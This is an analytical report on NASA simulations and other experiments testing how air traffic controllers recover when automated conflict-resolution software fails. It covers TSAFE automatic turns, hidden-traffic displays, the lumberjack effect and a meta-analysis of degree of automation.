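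At normal density, the participants had one loss of separation in about nine hours of manual work, a rate that would be alarming in a real control room. This is probably partly because they were students working unfamiliar airspace with a new tool. The comparison between modes is more reliable than the absolute numbers, since the same people worked the same traffic in both. At three times normal traffic, the resolver's suggestions prevented about six in every seven losses.

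The resolver alone was not safe enough either. At three times normal traffic, it left 3.5 losses of separation in half an hour, which Homola considered unacceptable to the industry and to passengers. The design relied on a short-term layer such as TSAFE, which the study did not include, to handle the conflicts the resolver left unresolved.

At 1x, people requested a suggestion from the software in 73% of their attempts to resolve a conflict and changed 9% of the suggestions they received. At 3x, those figures were 96% and 3%. Yet they rated the suggestions as less acceptable at 3x (5.7 out of seven) than at 1x (6.6). Homola suspects that they accepted the suggestions out of necessity. At 3x they made about 109 attempts per run, or one every 16 seconds, which left hardly any time to examine a suggestion before sending it. In traffic this dense, a controller's approval is therefore a weak check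 on software errors.

The 2007 study deliberately excluded recovery. The resolver stopped offering solutions two minutes before loss of separation, so the display removed each conflict at that point to keep the comparison fair, and the participant moved on to the next. Homola suggested that later research study failure recovery, and asked whether people would recognise a detection failure in time to prevent a loss of separation.

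### What the controllers faced in July 2008

In the 2008 simulation, the resolver now worked by itself at two and three times normal traffic, and software also did the sector's routine work. The controllers watched a dimmed display, and the software alerted them to a conflict only when less than three minutes remained before loss of separation. In half the runs, they had to find a solution themselves. In the other half, TSAFE was active and sent a turn to an aircraft 90 seconds before the loss.

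These times are longer than the ones Erzberger and Heere had proposed, by a minute for the alert and half a minute for the automatic turn. For the head-on pair in the first section, 90 seconds was enough for one aircraft to turn clear with 34 seconds to spare. A controller had to use those 34 seconds to notice the conflict and decide what to do, but TSAFE takes almost no time to do either. Its message can still take up to 12 seconds to arrive over the radar-based link that Erzberger and Heere recommend, because the rotating antenna has to be facing the aircraft.

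The researchers scripted events that the resolver could not predict, so that the controllers would have failures to recover from. Some aircraft turned off their planned routes without warning, and others began to descend early. Still others lost their data link, so the software could not send them a new path. The first two kinds of event cause problems because a resolver predicts conflicts from each aircraft's expected path. When an aircraft leaves that path, it can be two minutes from a conflict that the resolver did not predict.

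The unexpected turns and descents produced missed conflicts, but unlike the one in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, these normally set off an alert. Once alerted, the controllers only had to understand the problem and choose an instruction.

Each 30-minute run had an average of 2.25 scripted near-term conflicts, or one every 13 minutes. This rate was a compromise, because more frequent failures would have produced more data but kept the controllers waiting for the next one throughout the run. Even at this rate, they had far more reason to expect a failure than controllers would in actual operations.

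The ground-side analysis is based on three current controllers. Homola had found the 2007 study's results so variable that they may have hidden real differences. He blamed the small sample and the mix of retired controllers and students, and recommended a larger, more uniform group. The three current controllers are more uniform, and they have the up-to-date skills and habits that a study of recovery needs. Their results also aren't averaged with those of people who have never separated real aircraft. But the group is smaller than before, and one unusually quick or slow controller would shift every average by a third of the gap between that controller and the average of the other two.

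### Nearly all routine conflicts, three-quarters of the scripted ones

The system resolved between 98.13% and 99.87% of routine conflicts, but traffic at these densities produces so many conflicts that even these rates would leave some unresolved. In a run with 70 conflicts, about as many as the 3x scenarios had in 2007, the lower rate would leave 1.3 unresolved per run on average, and the higher rate would leave one every 11 runs.

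About 75% of the scripted conflicts were resolved, with little difference between 2x and 3x traffic. The software handled the additional conflicts at 3x, so a controller faced about two emergencies per run at either density, which may explain the similar results. The finding therefore may not contradict the National Research Council's model, in which denser traffic leaves less time and fewer safe solutions. Denser traffic could still have made each emergency harder by leaving less empty airspace to turn into.

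The sample is also too small to rule out an effect of traffic density. Sixteen runs at the average rate would contain 36 scripted conflicts. If controllers resolved 27 of those, the true success rate could plausibly be between 59% and 86%. If the 36 conflicts were split evenly between the two densities, a comparison of 18 against 18 could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. These estimates also assume that each conflict was an independent trial, but the same three people handled all of them.

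Losses of separation were concentrated where the warning was shortest, as Erzberger and Heere's geometry predicts. This suggests that time was a bigger obstacle than judgement, since even a sensible turn fails if the controller chooses it 20 seconds too late. The 75% success rate therefore depends on the mix of events in the scripts. It would have been lower with more early descents close to other traffic, and higher with more conflicts that gave a full three minutes' warning.

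The controllers reported a low workload, which was one of the aims of the concept and left them free to concentrate on an emergency. Their ratings are a weaker guide to how busy they would be in service. Homola notes that in an earlier NASA simulation, where controllers did many of their normal duties, they rated their workload at nearly four out of seven in ordinary traffic. In the same traffic in 2007, when they only had to resolve conflicts, the ratings hardly rose above one. The 2008 controllers also had software to do the routine work, so their ratings apply only to a control room that has automated it.

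In one case, a lost data link hid a conflict from the controller, which is a more serious failure than a late alert. Software that assumes an aircraft will follow the path it was sent may predict no conflict even though the message never arrived and the aircraft is still flying its old route. Without an alert, the controller would have to pick out the two aircraft from dozens of dimmed symbols, having had no reason to follow either. The failure combines the two problems from the previous section, a missed conflict and a controller who has only been watching. A single case can't establish how often controllers would catch such a conflict, but it shows that a fault in one part of the system can disable the conflict alert.

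### Controllers and software turning aircraft against each other

A different problem arose when the controller and the software both responded. Sometimes a turn chosen by one cancelled the benefit of a turn chosen by the other.

In the simulation's companion paper, *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations*, Homola, Mercer and colleagues (2009) looked closely at two of the scripted situations. When TSAFE was off, controllers tended to give a single turn or change of height, usually to only one of the two aircraft. When it was on, they tended to add manoeuvres of their own to the turn that TSAFE had sent, and more often moved both aircraft. So controllers kept working on the conflict after TSAFE had acted, using its turn as one half of a joint solution.

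Often that is a good idea, because two aircraft turning apart open the gap about twice as fast as one. The danger is that two sensible turns can make a bad pair. Erzberger and Heere's crossing example, 73 seconds before loss of separation, contains a clear case. With a 30-degree bank, the options include:

| Northbound aircraft | Westbound aircraft | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right | Flies straight on | 8.5 miles |
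| Flies straight on | Turns left | 5.0 miles |
| Turns right | Turns left | 1.3 miles |
| Turns left | Turns right | 14.5 miles |

Suppose TSAFE turns the northbound aircraft right, and the controller, unaware of this, turns the westbound one left. Either turn alone would have resolved the conflict. Together they send both aircraft into the same airspace, and the pair comes closer than if neither had turned (about 1.9 miles on the same figures). The opposite pair of turns gives by far the widest separation of the four. A controller who wants to help therefore has to know which way the software is turning its aircraft before giving an instruction.

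In the mid-air collision at Überlingen in southern Germany, the controller's instruction contradicted the command from the on-board collision avoidance system. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on a testbed for detecting conflicts, cites the accident as showing that the on-board command must always take precedence. Pilots can follow this rule because they receive both commands and can ignore one. In the NASA case, the two commands may go to different aircraft, so each crew hears only one instruction and obeys it, with no reason to suspect a contradiction.

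Erzberger and Heere's proposal offers some protection, because it displays the intended turn to the controller before TSAFE sends it. That works only if the controller has time to read the display, and under pressure a controller may look at the aircraft and start giving instructions. Erzberger and Heere proposed that TSAFE use both turns and changes of height, but noted that turns may be less likely to interfere with the on-board system, which commands only climbs and descents. Favouring turns would not prevent clashes with the controller's instructions, because the controller can use both kinds of manoeuvre.

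Homola and colleagues also report that the air navigation service provider, the organisation that employs the controllers, needs final authority over whether TSAFE's manoeuvres are sent to aircraft. A good argument for this is that a controller may have just spoken to one of the pilots, or may know that an aircraft has lost its data link, and the software has neither piece of information. The argument against it comes from the one-minute delay in the crossing example. TSAFE exists to back up controllers who are slow or looking elsewhere, and if it has to wait for their approval, a recoverable conflict becomes an unavoidable one.

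A veto may satisfy both sides better than a requirement to approve, because the turn goes ahead unless the controller objects. Erzberger and Heere's proposal already allows a veto, but the veto expires a minute before loss of separation, so the disagreement is about that last minute. Homola and colleagues also stress that controllers must be aware of the immediate traffic to decide well in so little time. A controller who has been watching a dimmed display may have the authority to block a turn but not know enough to judge whether it is wrong.

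Erzberger and Heere would not penalise a controller who deliberately let a conflict run below one minute so that TSAFE would resolve it. They would hold controllers responsible if an instruction they gave in the final minute caused the loss of separation. This rule may discourage controllers from ordering the opposing turns, but it could also give them a reason to stay silent even when the software has misread the situation.

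### From 75% to losses of separation

The success rate means little without the number of failures it applies to:

expected losses = late conflicts × share that controllers fail to resolve

In the simulation this comes to 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56 losses of separation per run, which is about one every 53 minutes in each simulated position. No aviation authority would accept that rate, but the researchers chose the failure rate for the experiment, and nothing suggests that real aircraft would depart from their planned paths into a conflict every 13 minutes.

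It is more useful to calculate how rare late conflicts would have to be to keep losses of separation within the FAA's limit. According to Homola, the FAA counted 681 operational errors (losses of separation caused by a controller's mistake) in its two most serious categories in 2005, against its own limit of 637. A hypothetical network of 500 sectors, each open 16 hours a day, would have 2.92 million sector-hours a year. If controllers resolve 75% of late conflicts, the network can have 2,548 of them a year before it reaches 637 losses. That is one for every 1,150 sector-hours or so, about 5,000 times rarer than in the simulation. If controllers resolved 90%, the network could have 2.5 times as many late conflicts for the same number of losses.

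The calculation makes the system look safer than it is by leaving out the routine conflicts that the resolver fails to clear. At 3x there would be so many routine conflicts that failing to clear even 0.1% of them would exceed the allowance many times over. But the calculation also overstates the problem, because the FAA's limit covered only the more serious errors and some losses of separation in the simulation may have been slight.

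The NASA researchers thought that the controllers had done remarkably well, but that relying on them to do so would be bad design. The controllers had been watching traffic too dense to follow and had at most three minutes' warning, and they still resolved three-quarters of the conflicts that the software had failed to. But a safety layer that fails one time in four needs other layers around it that rarely fail, and it can't justify adding more aircraft. The National Research Council had similarly advised a decade earlier designing systems that don't depend on skills likely to fade.

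The 2008 test also weakens a claim made for TSAFE. Erzberger and Heere argued that automating rare, urgent conflicts would be unlikely to erode controllers' skills, because controllers would still manage the rest of the traffic by conventional methods. In the test, software managed the rest of the traffic as well. The three controllers brought their skills from jobs in which they still separated aircraft every day. Controllers who had only ever worked with the resolver would lack that practice and might not reach 75%.

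### A full outage at 3x

The 2008 simulation never removed all the automation. While a controller dealt with an early descent, the resolver continued to clear the other conflicts, the detection software continued to search for new ones, and alerts identified the aircraft that mattered. Traffic density made no difference because software handled the extra conflicts. That finding does not apply to an outage, when the controller has to resolve every conflict in the sector. Going by the 2007 scenarios, a controller at 3x without the software would have a new conflict to resolve every 27 seconds, or about 67 in half an hour, compared with 2.25 in the 2008 simulation.

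The closest evidence on recovery from an automation failure comes from the 2007 manual runs at three times normal traffic, which removed only the automated resolver. Participants still had perfect conflict detection, coloured alerts, a planning tool and a data link. They had no other duties and knew from the start that they would be resolving the conflicts themselves. Even so, there were 28 losses of separation per run. In a real outage, a controller would probably have to find conflicts unaided and give every instruction by radio, after a period of having little to do.

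Other differences would help the controller. The 2007 scenarios kept feeding in traffic at the full rate for the whole run, whereas supervisors in an outage would stop aircraft from entering the sector and call in help. When the resolver failed, it would also have already dealt with most conflicts due in the next eight minutes, since it acted on conflicts up to eight minutes ahead when it ran alone in 2007. Aircraft that had received new paths would keep flying them. If nothing unexpected happened, losses of separation would be fairly rare at first, then become much more frequent as aircraft reached conflicts the resolver had not yet dealt with.

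On this reasoning, a controller in an outage might have more time before the first loss of separation than one facing a sudden turn, but would also have far more to do. In those few minutes, the controller would have to restore the dimmed aircraft to full brightness, work out where some 90 of them were going, and start moving the ones on conflicting paths. At 3x, overlapping labels would add to the work. When the NASA team tried showing that many aircraft in the normal format, separating the labels would have taken nearly all of a controller's time.

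## NASA's tests of controllers who no longer look for conflicts

In the 2008 simulation, controllers stopped searching for conflicts and waited for the software to alert them. The same NASA laboratory ran four more simulations between 2010 and 2015 that help show whether controllers who rely on alerts can still resolve a conflict. The 2010 and 2012 simulations had whole teams work with the software and recorded the conflicts it left unresolved. The two 2015 simulations gave each controller a single sector and separated the task of finding conflicts from that of resolving them.

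### Three-hour runs with storms and arrival times

Most simulations are too short to include boredom, fatigue or a change of shift, but *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) describes four three-hour runs from early 2010 that were long enough for all three. The participants were active and recently retired controllers and supervisors, fifteen according to the paper's summary but thirteen according to its detailed list. They staffed eight high-altitude sectors, working an hour at a time with half-hour breaks. Each run had 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, and one sector at times held more than 60, though the normal limit is 18.

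The software detected conflicts and resolved most of them. If a loss of separation was predicted in less than three minutes, TSAFE calculated a turn and sent it two minutes before the predicted loss. Controllers handled the conflicts the software passed to them, steered aircraft around storms, kept arrivals on schedule and put aircraft back on course after a TSAFE turn.

These duties kept the controllers busy. In *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, Homola, Martin and colleagues counted 5,059 instructions from controllers, nearly one a minute in each sector. Only 8% were for conflicts. The participants said that spotting an imminent conflict without the software would have been "almost impossible".

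The scripts contained 1,450 losses of separation that would have happened if nobody had acted, and 42 losses actually occurred. The researchers counted only losses that lasted at least 12 seconds with less than 800 feet between the aircraft vertically, so the figure leaves out slight breaches of the 1,000-foot minimum. Prevot reports the causes, and some losses had more than one:

| Cause | Share of the 42 losses |
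|---|---|
| Software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 64% |
| A TSAFE turn took an aircraft off its route and into a new conflict | 24% |
| The resolver or planning tool produced an inadequate solution | 19% |
| Controller made an error or misjudged the situation | 12% |
| Controller and software gave clashing solutions | 12% |
| The person flying the simulated aircraft made a mistake | 5% |

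None of the 42 losses of separation developed directly from a conflict that the software had found at least three minutes ahead. In 69% of them, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, which makes its path harder to predict. In 22 cases, a TSAFE turn either caused the loss or failed to prevent it. The researchers deliberately gave controllers no way to switch TSAFE off, and many controllers wanted more control over it. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) quotes a participant from a set of shorter runs in the same experiment who said that controller and automation "fought against each other at times".

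Those shorter runs had two losses of separation at about one and a half times normal traffic and 18 at twice normal traffic. The number of aircraft in a sector was a poor predictor of how many TSAFE turns it would receive. One small sector, where arrivals and departures crossed the paths of level traffic, received 55% of all TSAFE turns, although two of the other three sectors held more aircraft.

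In the three-hour runs, the software detected 361 conflicts less than three minutes before the predicted loss of separation. Even if all 42 losses came from these late conflicts, only 12% of them ended in a loss, compared with 25% of the scripted ones in 2008. But the 361 were predictions, and some might not have led to a loss even if no one had intervened. The improvement may therefore be smaller than it looks, and much of it was due to TSAFE.

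Nearly half the losses (20 of 42) came in the last of the three hours. Thirteen of the 42 came in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's one-hour shift, which is too few to show that handovers caused any of them, although a controller who has just taken over a sector has to learn the traffic quickly. Those minutes make up 22% of the shift, so about nine losses would be expected then by chance.

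The participants also disagreed about who should be responsible for a late conflict. Of the 18 responses to a question about whether a controller who intervenes becomes responsible, 16 were yes and two were blank. In their comments, however, some participants made an exception for conflicts that the software hands over with only a minute or two left.

### Four stages from near current-day work to near-full automation

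In August 2012, the laboratory compared four stages through which automation might enter service. Mercer, Homola and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, recruited seven front-line managers, six of them current and one recently retired. Five worked as radar controllers in adjacent Cleveland sectors, and two supervised. Each stage had six 40-minute runs, and traffic increased along with the automation:

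| Who resolved conflicts | Aircraft with a data link | Peak aircraft per sector | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, with a list of predicted conflicts | None | 18 | 2 |
| Controller, with a tool for testing changes of path | 25% | 22 | 6 |
| Controller, with solutions from the software on request | 50% | 27 | 15 |
| Software, with the controller supervising | 100% | 36 | 2 |

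The most automated stage had as few losses of separation as the stage near current-day work, with twice the traffic. Controllers also rated their workload lowest and their awareness highest in this stage. The awareness ratings are weak evidence, since Willems and Truitt had found that controllers who only monitored didn't notice how much awareness they had lost. Controllers worked through the stages in a fixed order, because participants in a trial run had struggled to keep the differences straight. They therefore had the most practice when they reached the most automated stage.

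Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013), in *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team*, examined the two losses of separation at that stage. In one, a person flying a simulated aircraft ignored a controller's instruction to stay at a particular flight level. In the other, a mistake in the scenario placed two departing aircraft so close together that the controller below had no fair chance to separate them before they entered the test sectors. In both cases the aircraft stayed at least 4.5 miles apart. The researchers attributed both losses to the simulation and concluded that the system had kept aircraft safely separated. That explanation is fair for the scenario mistake, but the ignored instruction is harder to dismiss because real pilots sometimes fail to comply too, and a system that relies on predicted paths has to cope when they do.

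The 15 losses in the third stage are more surprising. That stage had about as many conflicts as the most automated one, despite having a quarter fewer aircraft. Mercer and colleagues suspect that controllers were creating new conflicts with their own manoeuvres. The controllers were still responsible for every conflict, in traffic 50% above normal, and had to treat aircraft with and without a data link differently.

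Controllers in the most automated stage also had few chances to recover from a late detection. In *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior during a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues analysed 1,076 conflicts that either ended in a loss of separation or led someone to act. Only 4% of those in the most automated stage were detected with three minutes or less to go, compared with 13% in the third stage. Early detection therefore accounts for much of the good safety record, which is little evidence of how well the controllers would have handled a string of late conflicts.

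The choice of manoeuvre changed more than anything else. In near current-day work, 83% of solutions were changes of height and 10% were changes of route or heading. In the most automated stage, the figures were 19% and 75%. Part of the shift came from the software, which rarely changed an aircraft's height, but the controllers had also come to prefer new routes, probably because of the data link. A controller who turns an aircraft by voice has to call again later to put it back on course, whereas a data link can deliver the whole new route in one message. If the data link failed, controllers would have to replace the method they had come to use most with one they had used much less.

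### Passive and active supervision

Controllers had different ideas of what supervising the software meant. In the most automated stage, they could block the software from sending instructions to a particular aircraft, which they could not do in 2010. The five controllers did this 100 times in six runs, for an average of 115 seconds each time.

The controller of sector 38 was the most active. He sent the largest share of his instructions before the software had begun to work on a conflict, and he blocked the software most often. In one case, he wrote, "I saw the potential loss of separation before the computer". The controller of sector 49 left most conflicts to the software, said its tools reduced workload or increased awareness, and never rated the workload above two out of six.

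The active style may be better preparation for a failure, because a controller who looks for conflicts before the software reports them is still practising the skill needed when the software misses one. However, while a block is in place, the aircraft has no automatic protection, and the longest block lasted more than six minutes. A controller who forgot about a block would have removed that protection without replacing it.

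The comparison can't show which style is safer, since the software did not fail and each sector had only one controller. The two sectors also differed. Aircraft spent longer in sector 49 than in any other, and few were climbing or descending, so its controller had less reason to step in. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that the styles may have been due as much to the sectors as to the controllers.

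### March 2015: searching for conflicts without the routine work

Handing each aircraft to the next sector and speaking to its pilot give a controller reasons to look at it. If software takes over these tasks, the controller has more time to search for conflicts but less contact with the traffic. Claudatos's master's thesis, *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* (2018), used data from a March 2015 NASA simulation to see which effect was stronger.

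Eight retired controllers, averaging about 25 years' experience, each worked a single Cleveland sector alone for 60 minutes at a time. Traffic was either normal, with an average of 11.5 aircraft in the sector, or about 20% above normal, with an average of 15. Controllers handed over aircraft and spoke to pilots themselves in half the runs, while software did this by data link in the other half. In every run, the controllers had to find conflicts without help and mark them with a keyboard command, but they did not resolve them.

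| | Normal traffic | 20% more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Average warning, routine work by hand | 247 s | 304 s |
| Average warning, routine work automated | 259 s | 286 s |
| Conflicts missed, routine work by hand | 5% | 11% |
| Conflicts missed, routine work automated | 3% | 4% |

According to the thesis's abstract, detection fell significantly in heavier traffic only when controllers had no automated support, but the results do not show this. The one significant change in that comparison was that controllers without support marked conflicts 57 seconds earlier in heavier traffic, which researchers normally count as an improvement. The average counts a missed conflict as zero seconds of warning, so the gain for detected conflicts was larger, at roughly 80 seconds.

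The share of conflicts missed did rise, from 5% to 11%, but Claudatos reports no significance test for it. Based on the average number of conflicts per run, that is about four misses in 76 conflicts and ten in 88, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The pattern is still plausible, and it would matter if it held up, because a missed conflict is far more dangerous than one found a minute late.

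Claudatos suggests that controllers in light traffic watched a pair of aircraft they were unsure about and marked it only when they would normally have acted. If so, the times show when controllers decided, and they may have noticed the conflict much earlier. The same doubt applies to other experiments that rely on a button or keyboard command.

The study found no sign that automating routine work made controllers worse at finding conflicts, at least over an hour. They missed fewer conflicts with the software's help at both traffic levels. But they were still searching for conflicts the whole time, so the result supports automating the routine work but doesn't show the effect of automating the search itself.

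### May 2015: hiding the traffic

Two months later, the laboratory tested a condition in which controllers did not search for conflicts at all. The radar display showed no aircraft until the software predicted a conflict. Then all the traffic appeared at once, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict. When the software no longer detected a conflict, the screen went blank again. In the comparison condition, controllers watched the traffic as they do today, marked each conflict they found and resolved it.

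Eight retired controllers worked both conditions in runs of 20 and 60 minutes. Traffic in the sector peaked at 18 aircraft at normal density and 22 when density was 20% higher. The researchers withheld the tools for testing a new path, so the controllers had to work out each solution themselves. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) analysed all the runs and measured the time from the detection of a conflict to the controller's instruction. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues) then analysed the 60-minute runs separately.

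| | Traffic hidden | Controller searching |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction within 30 s, all runs | 49% | 59% |
| At normal traffic | 46% | 56% |
| At 20% more traffic | 51% | 64% |
| Instruction within 30 s, 60-minute runs only | 51% | 53% |
| Average time, 60-minute runs only | 45 s | 68 s |

Across all the runs, controllers appeared to resolve a conflict sooner if they had found it themselves. In the longer runs, that advantage nearly disappeared, and the average time was shorter when the traffic was hidden, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.088). The researchers suggest that an hour of searching may have tired the controllers and slowed them down.

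Another explanation comes from the screen recordings. Controllers who had been watching the traffic sometimes knew what they wanted to do but waited because a later instruction would fit better into their plan for the whole sector. They gave many instructions with less than 200 seconds left before the predicted loss of separation. Controllers who had just seen the traffic appear rarely waited that long, and instead resolved the immediate conflict and moved on. A long delay could therefore mean either that a controller was confused or that they understood the traffic well enough to wait.

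The measurements also slightly favour the searching controllers, which would exaggerate any harm from hiding the traffic. Their response times were measured only from when they typed the command, so anyone who typed it late would appear to respond faster. When the hidden traffic reappeared, its labels often overlapped, and controllers may have had to untangle them before they could act.

When the traffic had been hidden, controllers chose simpler solutions, with more changes of height. This may be a sign of poor awareness, since a controller who knows little about the surrounding aircraft might prefer a manoeuvre that needs less planning. But changing height also avoided a problem with the display. As soon as a turn had resolved the conflict, the screen went blank, and the controller could no longer see when to bring the aircraft back on course. Controllers could bring the picture back by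 hand, but some found this awkward.

The researchers measured awareness by asking a yes-or-no question about the traffic every three minutes. Accuracy hardly differed, averaging about 72% with the traffic hidden and 76% with it visible. Both scores are unimpressive, since guessing would score 50%. Correct answers took 7.1 seconds with the traffic hidden and 6.1 seconds with it visible, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter much in a recovery.

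### From a blank screen to an instruction

Controllers who had been looking at an empty display took about 45 seconds on average to give an instruction in a sector with up to 22 aircraft. This is encouraging and suggests that an experienced controller can learn enough to resolve one conflict without having followed the traffic beforehand. The controllers may not have understood the whole sector in that time, since the software had already identified the two aircraft in conflict. They also saw the traffic again at each conflict, so only the first conflict in each run tested them without any earlier view of it.

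Whether 45 seconds is fast enough depends on the warning. For the head-on pair in the first section, adding the 17 seconds that pilots take to begin a turn gives these margins:

| Warning before loss of separation | Margin if one aircraft turns | Margin if both turn |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | −58 s | −21 s |
| 90 s | −28 s | 9 s |
| 180 s | 62 s | 99 s |

With three minutes' warning, the controller has time to spare. With 90 seconds, both aircraft must turn, and the time lost during the turns would use up the remaining nine seconds. With one minute, turning cannot keep them 5 miles apart. The estimate is probably pessimistic for an urgent conflict, because the controllers in May 2015 usually had more than 200 seconds left and no need to rush, but it is optimistic for the slower half of responses and for a controller who isn't expecting an alert.

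The 45 seconds also leave out the hardest part of handling a missed conflict, which is noticing it. A controller who had left the search to the software would have to do so without an alert or a highlighted pair before the 45 seconds began. The hidden-traffic condition could not test this, because the appearance of the aircraft alerted the controller. If the software had missed a conflict, the screen would have stayed blank and the controller could have done nothing about it. The March study did test noticing, but its controllers searched for conflicts throughout and knew that no software was searching for them.

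## Whether more automation makes its failures harder to handle

Hiding the traffic from NASA's controllers in May 2015 did little measurable harm, but the software that alerted them never failed. According to a widely cited hypothesis, handing more of a task to software improves results while the software works but makes them worse when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. If they are right, there is some evidence for the National Research Council's hypothetical curve, in which recovery time rises with automation.

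### What counts as more automation

The hypothesis divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A radar display that dims irrelevant aircraft automates part of the gathering. A conflict probe automates analysis, and an aid that recommends a climb automates the decision. NASA's resolver also automated the action, because it sent the new path to the aircraft without the controller having to do so.

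Within each stage, software can do more or less of the work, much as on the ten-level scale for decisions. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it reaches a later stage or does more within the same stage. This definition ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and it can't rank some pairs. For example, it can't rank a probe that shows only the most urgent conflict against an aid that offers several manoeuvres to choose from.

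In a talk at NASA, Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gave two main reasons why people lose track of a highly automated task. The first is that they look at it less. He models where people look with a simple sum:

likelihood of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Where a controller looks can be modeled as depending on salience (how much something stands out), effort (how far the eyes have to travel), expectancy (how often something happens there) and value (how much it matters to the task). A probe that hardly ever misses a conflict lowers expectancy for the traffic it hasn't flagged, so a controller who follows this model will look there less, even though a missed conflict matters as much as ever.

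The other reason is that people remember their own choices better than choices made for them, which the National Research Council had also suspected. If controllers lose awareness because they no longer make the choices, designers have to give some decisions back to them and accept less help from the software. But if the problem is that controllers can't see what the software is doing, a better display might restore their awareness without worsening routine performance, a possibility Wickens calls a "free lunch".

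### Comparing one stage with another

Arathi Sethumadhavan, then a doctoral student at Texas Tech University, tested the stages on an air traffic task in 2009. According to a university announcement published by AviationPros, a trade news site, she trained 72 people to use a simple simulator and divided them into four groups. The software colour-coded altitudes for one group, highlighted possible collisions for another, recommended ways to avoid them for a third, and resolved them automatically for the last. She stopped the simulation at random times and asked participants to recall each aircraft's position, altitude, heading, destination and call sign, among other details. Later the automation failed, and participants had to find a collision themselves.

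The colour-coding group remembered the traffic far better than the other three groups. People with more automation were slower to detect the collision after the failure, and participants with better awareness tended to take over faster. That fits with lost awareness causing slow recovery, but the correlation could also arise if more capable participants did better at both.

Practice may also explain part of the result. The participants were novices, and only the colour-coding group had been looking for collisions throughout. When the software failed, the others had to start a search they had barely practised. Professional controllers have years of practice at that search, so the gap between the groups might be smaller for them, at least until their skills began to fade.

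Sethumadhavan expected the first failure to make people more cautious, so she had them work through a second scenario in which the automation failed again. The groups with more automation still had poorer awareness and took longer to notice the failure, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. A person who has learned that the software can fail may be willing to check it more often but still not know the traffic well enough to catch its mistakes.

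The robotic arm experiment that Wickens described at NASA tested the trade-off more directly. Participants steered a simulated arm past hazards to a target by hand, with a line on the display showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh trial, the system received the wrong coordinates, which led the arm into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

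The autopilot gave the best results while it worked and the worst when it failed. The guidance line gave some of the benefit and did hardly any extra harm when it failed. The comparison is slightly unfair to the autopilot, because it would drive the arm into the table unless the participant stopped it, whereas in the other two conditions the arm would hit the table only if the participant steered it there. But software that sends instructions to aircraft can also cause harm if nobody intervenes. In NASA's three-hour runs, some automatic turns led to new conflicts, and doing nothing left the aircraft on a bad path.

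### The first failure of a resolution aid

In Singapore, Fitri Trapsilawati, Wickens, Chun-Hsien Chen and colleagues tested an aid that recommends how to resolve a conflict and lets the controller accept or reject each recommendation. According to Wickens, controllers did much better with the aid than without it when its advice was correct, which suggests why they might come to rely on it.

The researchers then made the aid fail in a realistic way. It recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb, that resolved the original conflict but created a new one with a third aircraft. A controller could avoid the new conflict only by checking a recommendation that looked reasonable and had always been right before. Unlike in a missed conflict or an outage, the aid appears to be working. In dense traffic, controllers may have little time for such a check, as NASA's 2007 study showed.

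Wickens pooled the results of two of these experiments, with 48 participants who all had air traffic control experience. They worked several blocks of traffic with an aid that made no errors before it gave its first bad recommendation. The share of conflicts they resolved dropped sharply on that first failure.

Half of the participants also had a vertical situation display, a side view that plots height against distance along the track and includes the recommended manoeuvre. A normal radar display is a map, so it gives height only as a number in each aircraft's label. To see that a climb will cross another aircraft's path, the controller has to read several labels and picture the heights. The side view helped a little while the aid was reliable, and it greatly reduced the loss at the first failure.

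This was also how the researchers tested making the aid more transparent. Wickens uses "transparent" both for software that explains what it is doing and why, and for software that gives a clear view of the raw data it uses. The side view provides the raw data. It lets the controller judge whether a climb will work, though it doesn't explain why the aid preferred a climb to a turn. In an emergency, the raw data may be more useful than an explanation, since a controller can reject an unsafe manoeuvre without knowing why the software recommended it.

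The side view may have worked so well partly because the failure was a bad climb, which is easier to see on a vertical display than a turn into a third aircraft would be. The display raised awareness scores in every condition, but most when the aid was fully reliable, whereas it helped performance most when the aid failed. This suggests that better awareness was not the only reason the display helped.

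The researchers compared controllers with and without the side view, but they did not compare a failed resolution aid with a failed conflict probe. Their results therefore show that relying on a decision aid hurts performance when the aid first fails, but not that it hurts more than relying on simpler automation would. Wickens acknowledged in 2021 that the full experiment had yet to be done.

Such experiments are also hard to make precise, because each person can experience only one first failure. Dividing 48 controllers into two equal groups gives 24 first failures per group. Later failures are easier to collect, but people may handle them differently. Merlo and colleagues found in 2000 that detection improves after the first failure, whereas Sethumadhavan's more automated groups had a lasting deficit. NASA's 2008 simulation had only three controllers, so at most three of the scripted conflicts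 could have been a controller's first failure, and the 75% success rate mainly describes people who had already seen the system fail.

### Eighteen experiments taken together

The main evidence for the hypothesis is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. Many of the original papers did not report the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two orders matched:

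Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of +1 means that every step up in automation went with a better result, and −1 means that every step went with a worse one. Three systems form three pairs. If failure performance got worse with more automation in two of the pairs and better in the third, tau would be (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33. (The version for tied results is slightly more complicated.) The averages across experiments were:

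| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual | 9 | −0.34 |
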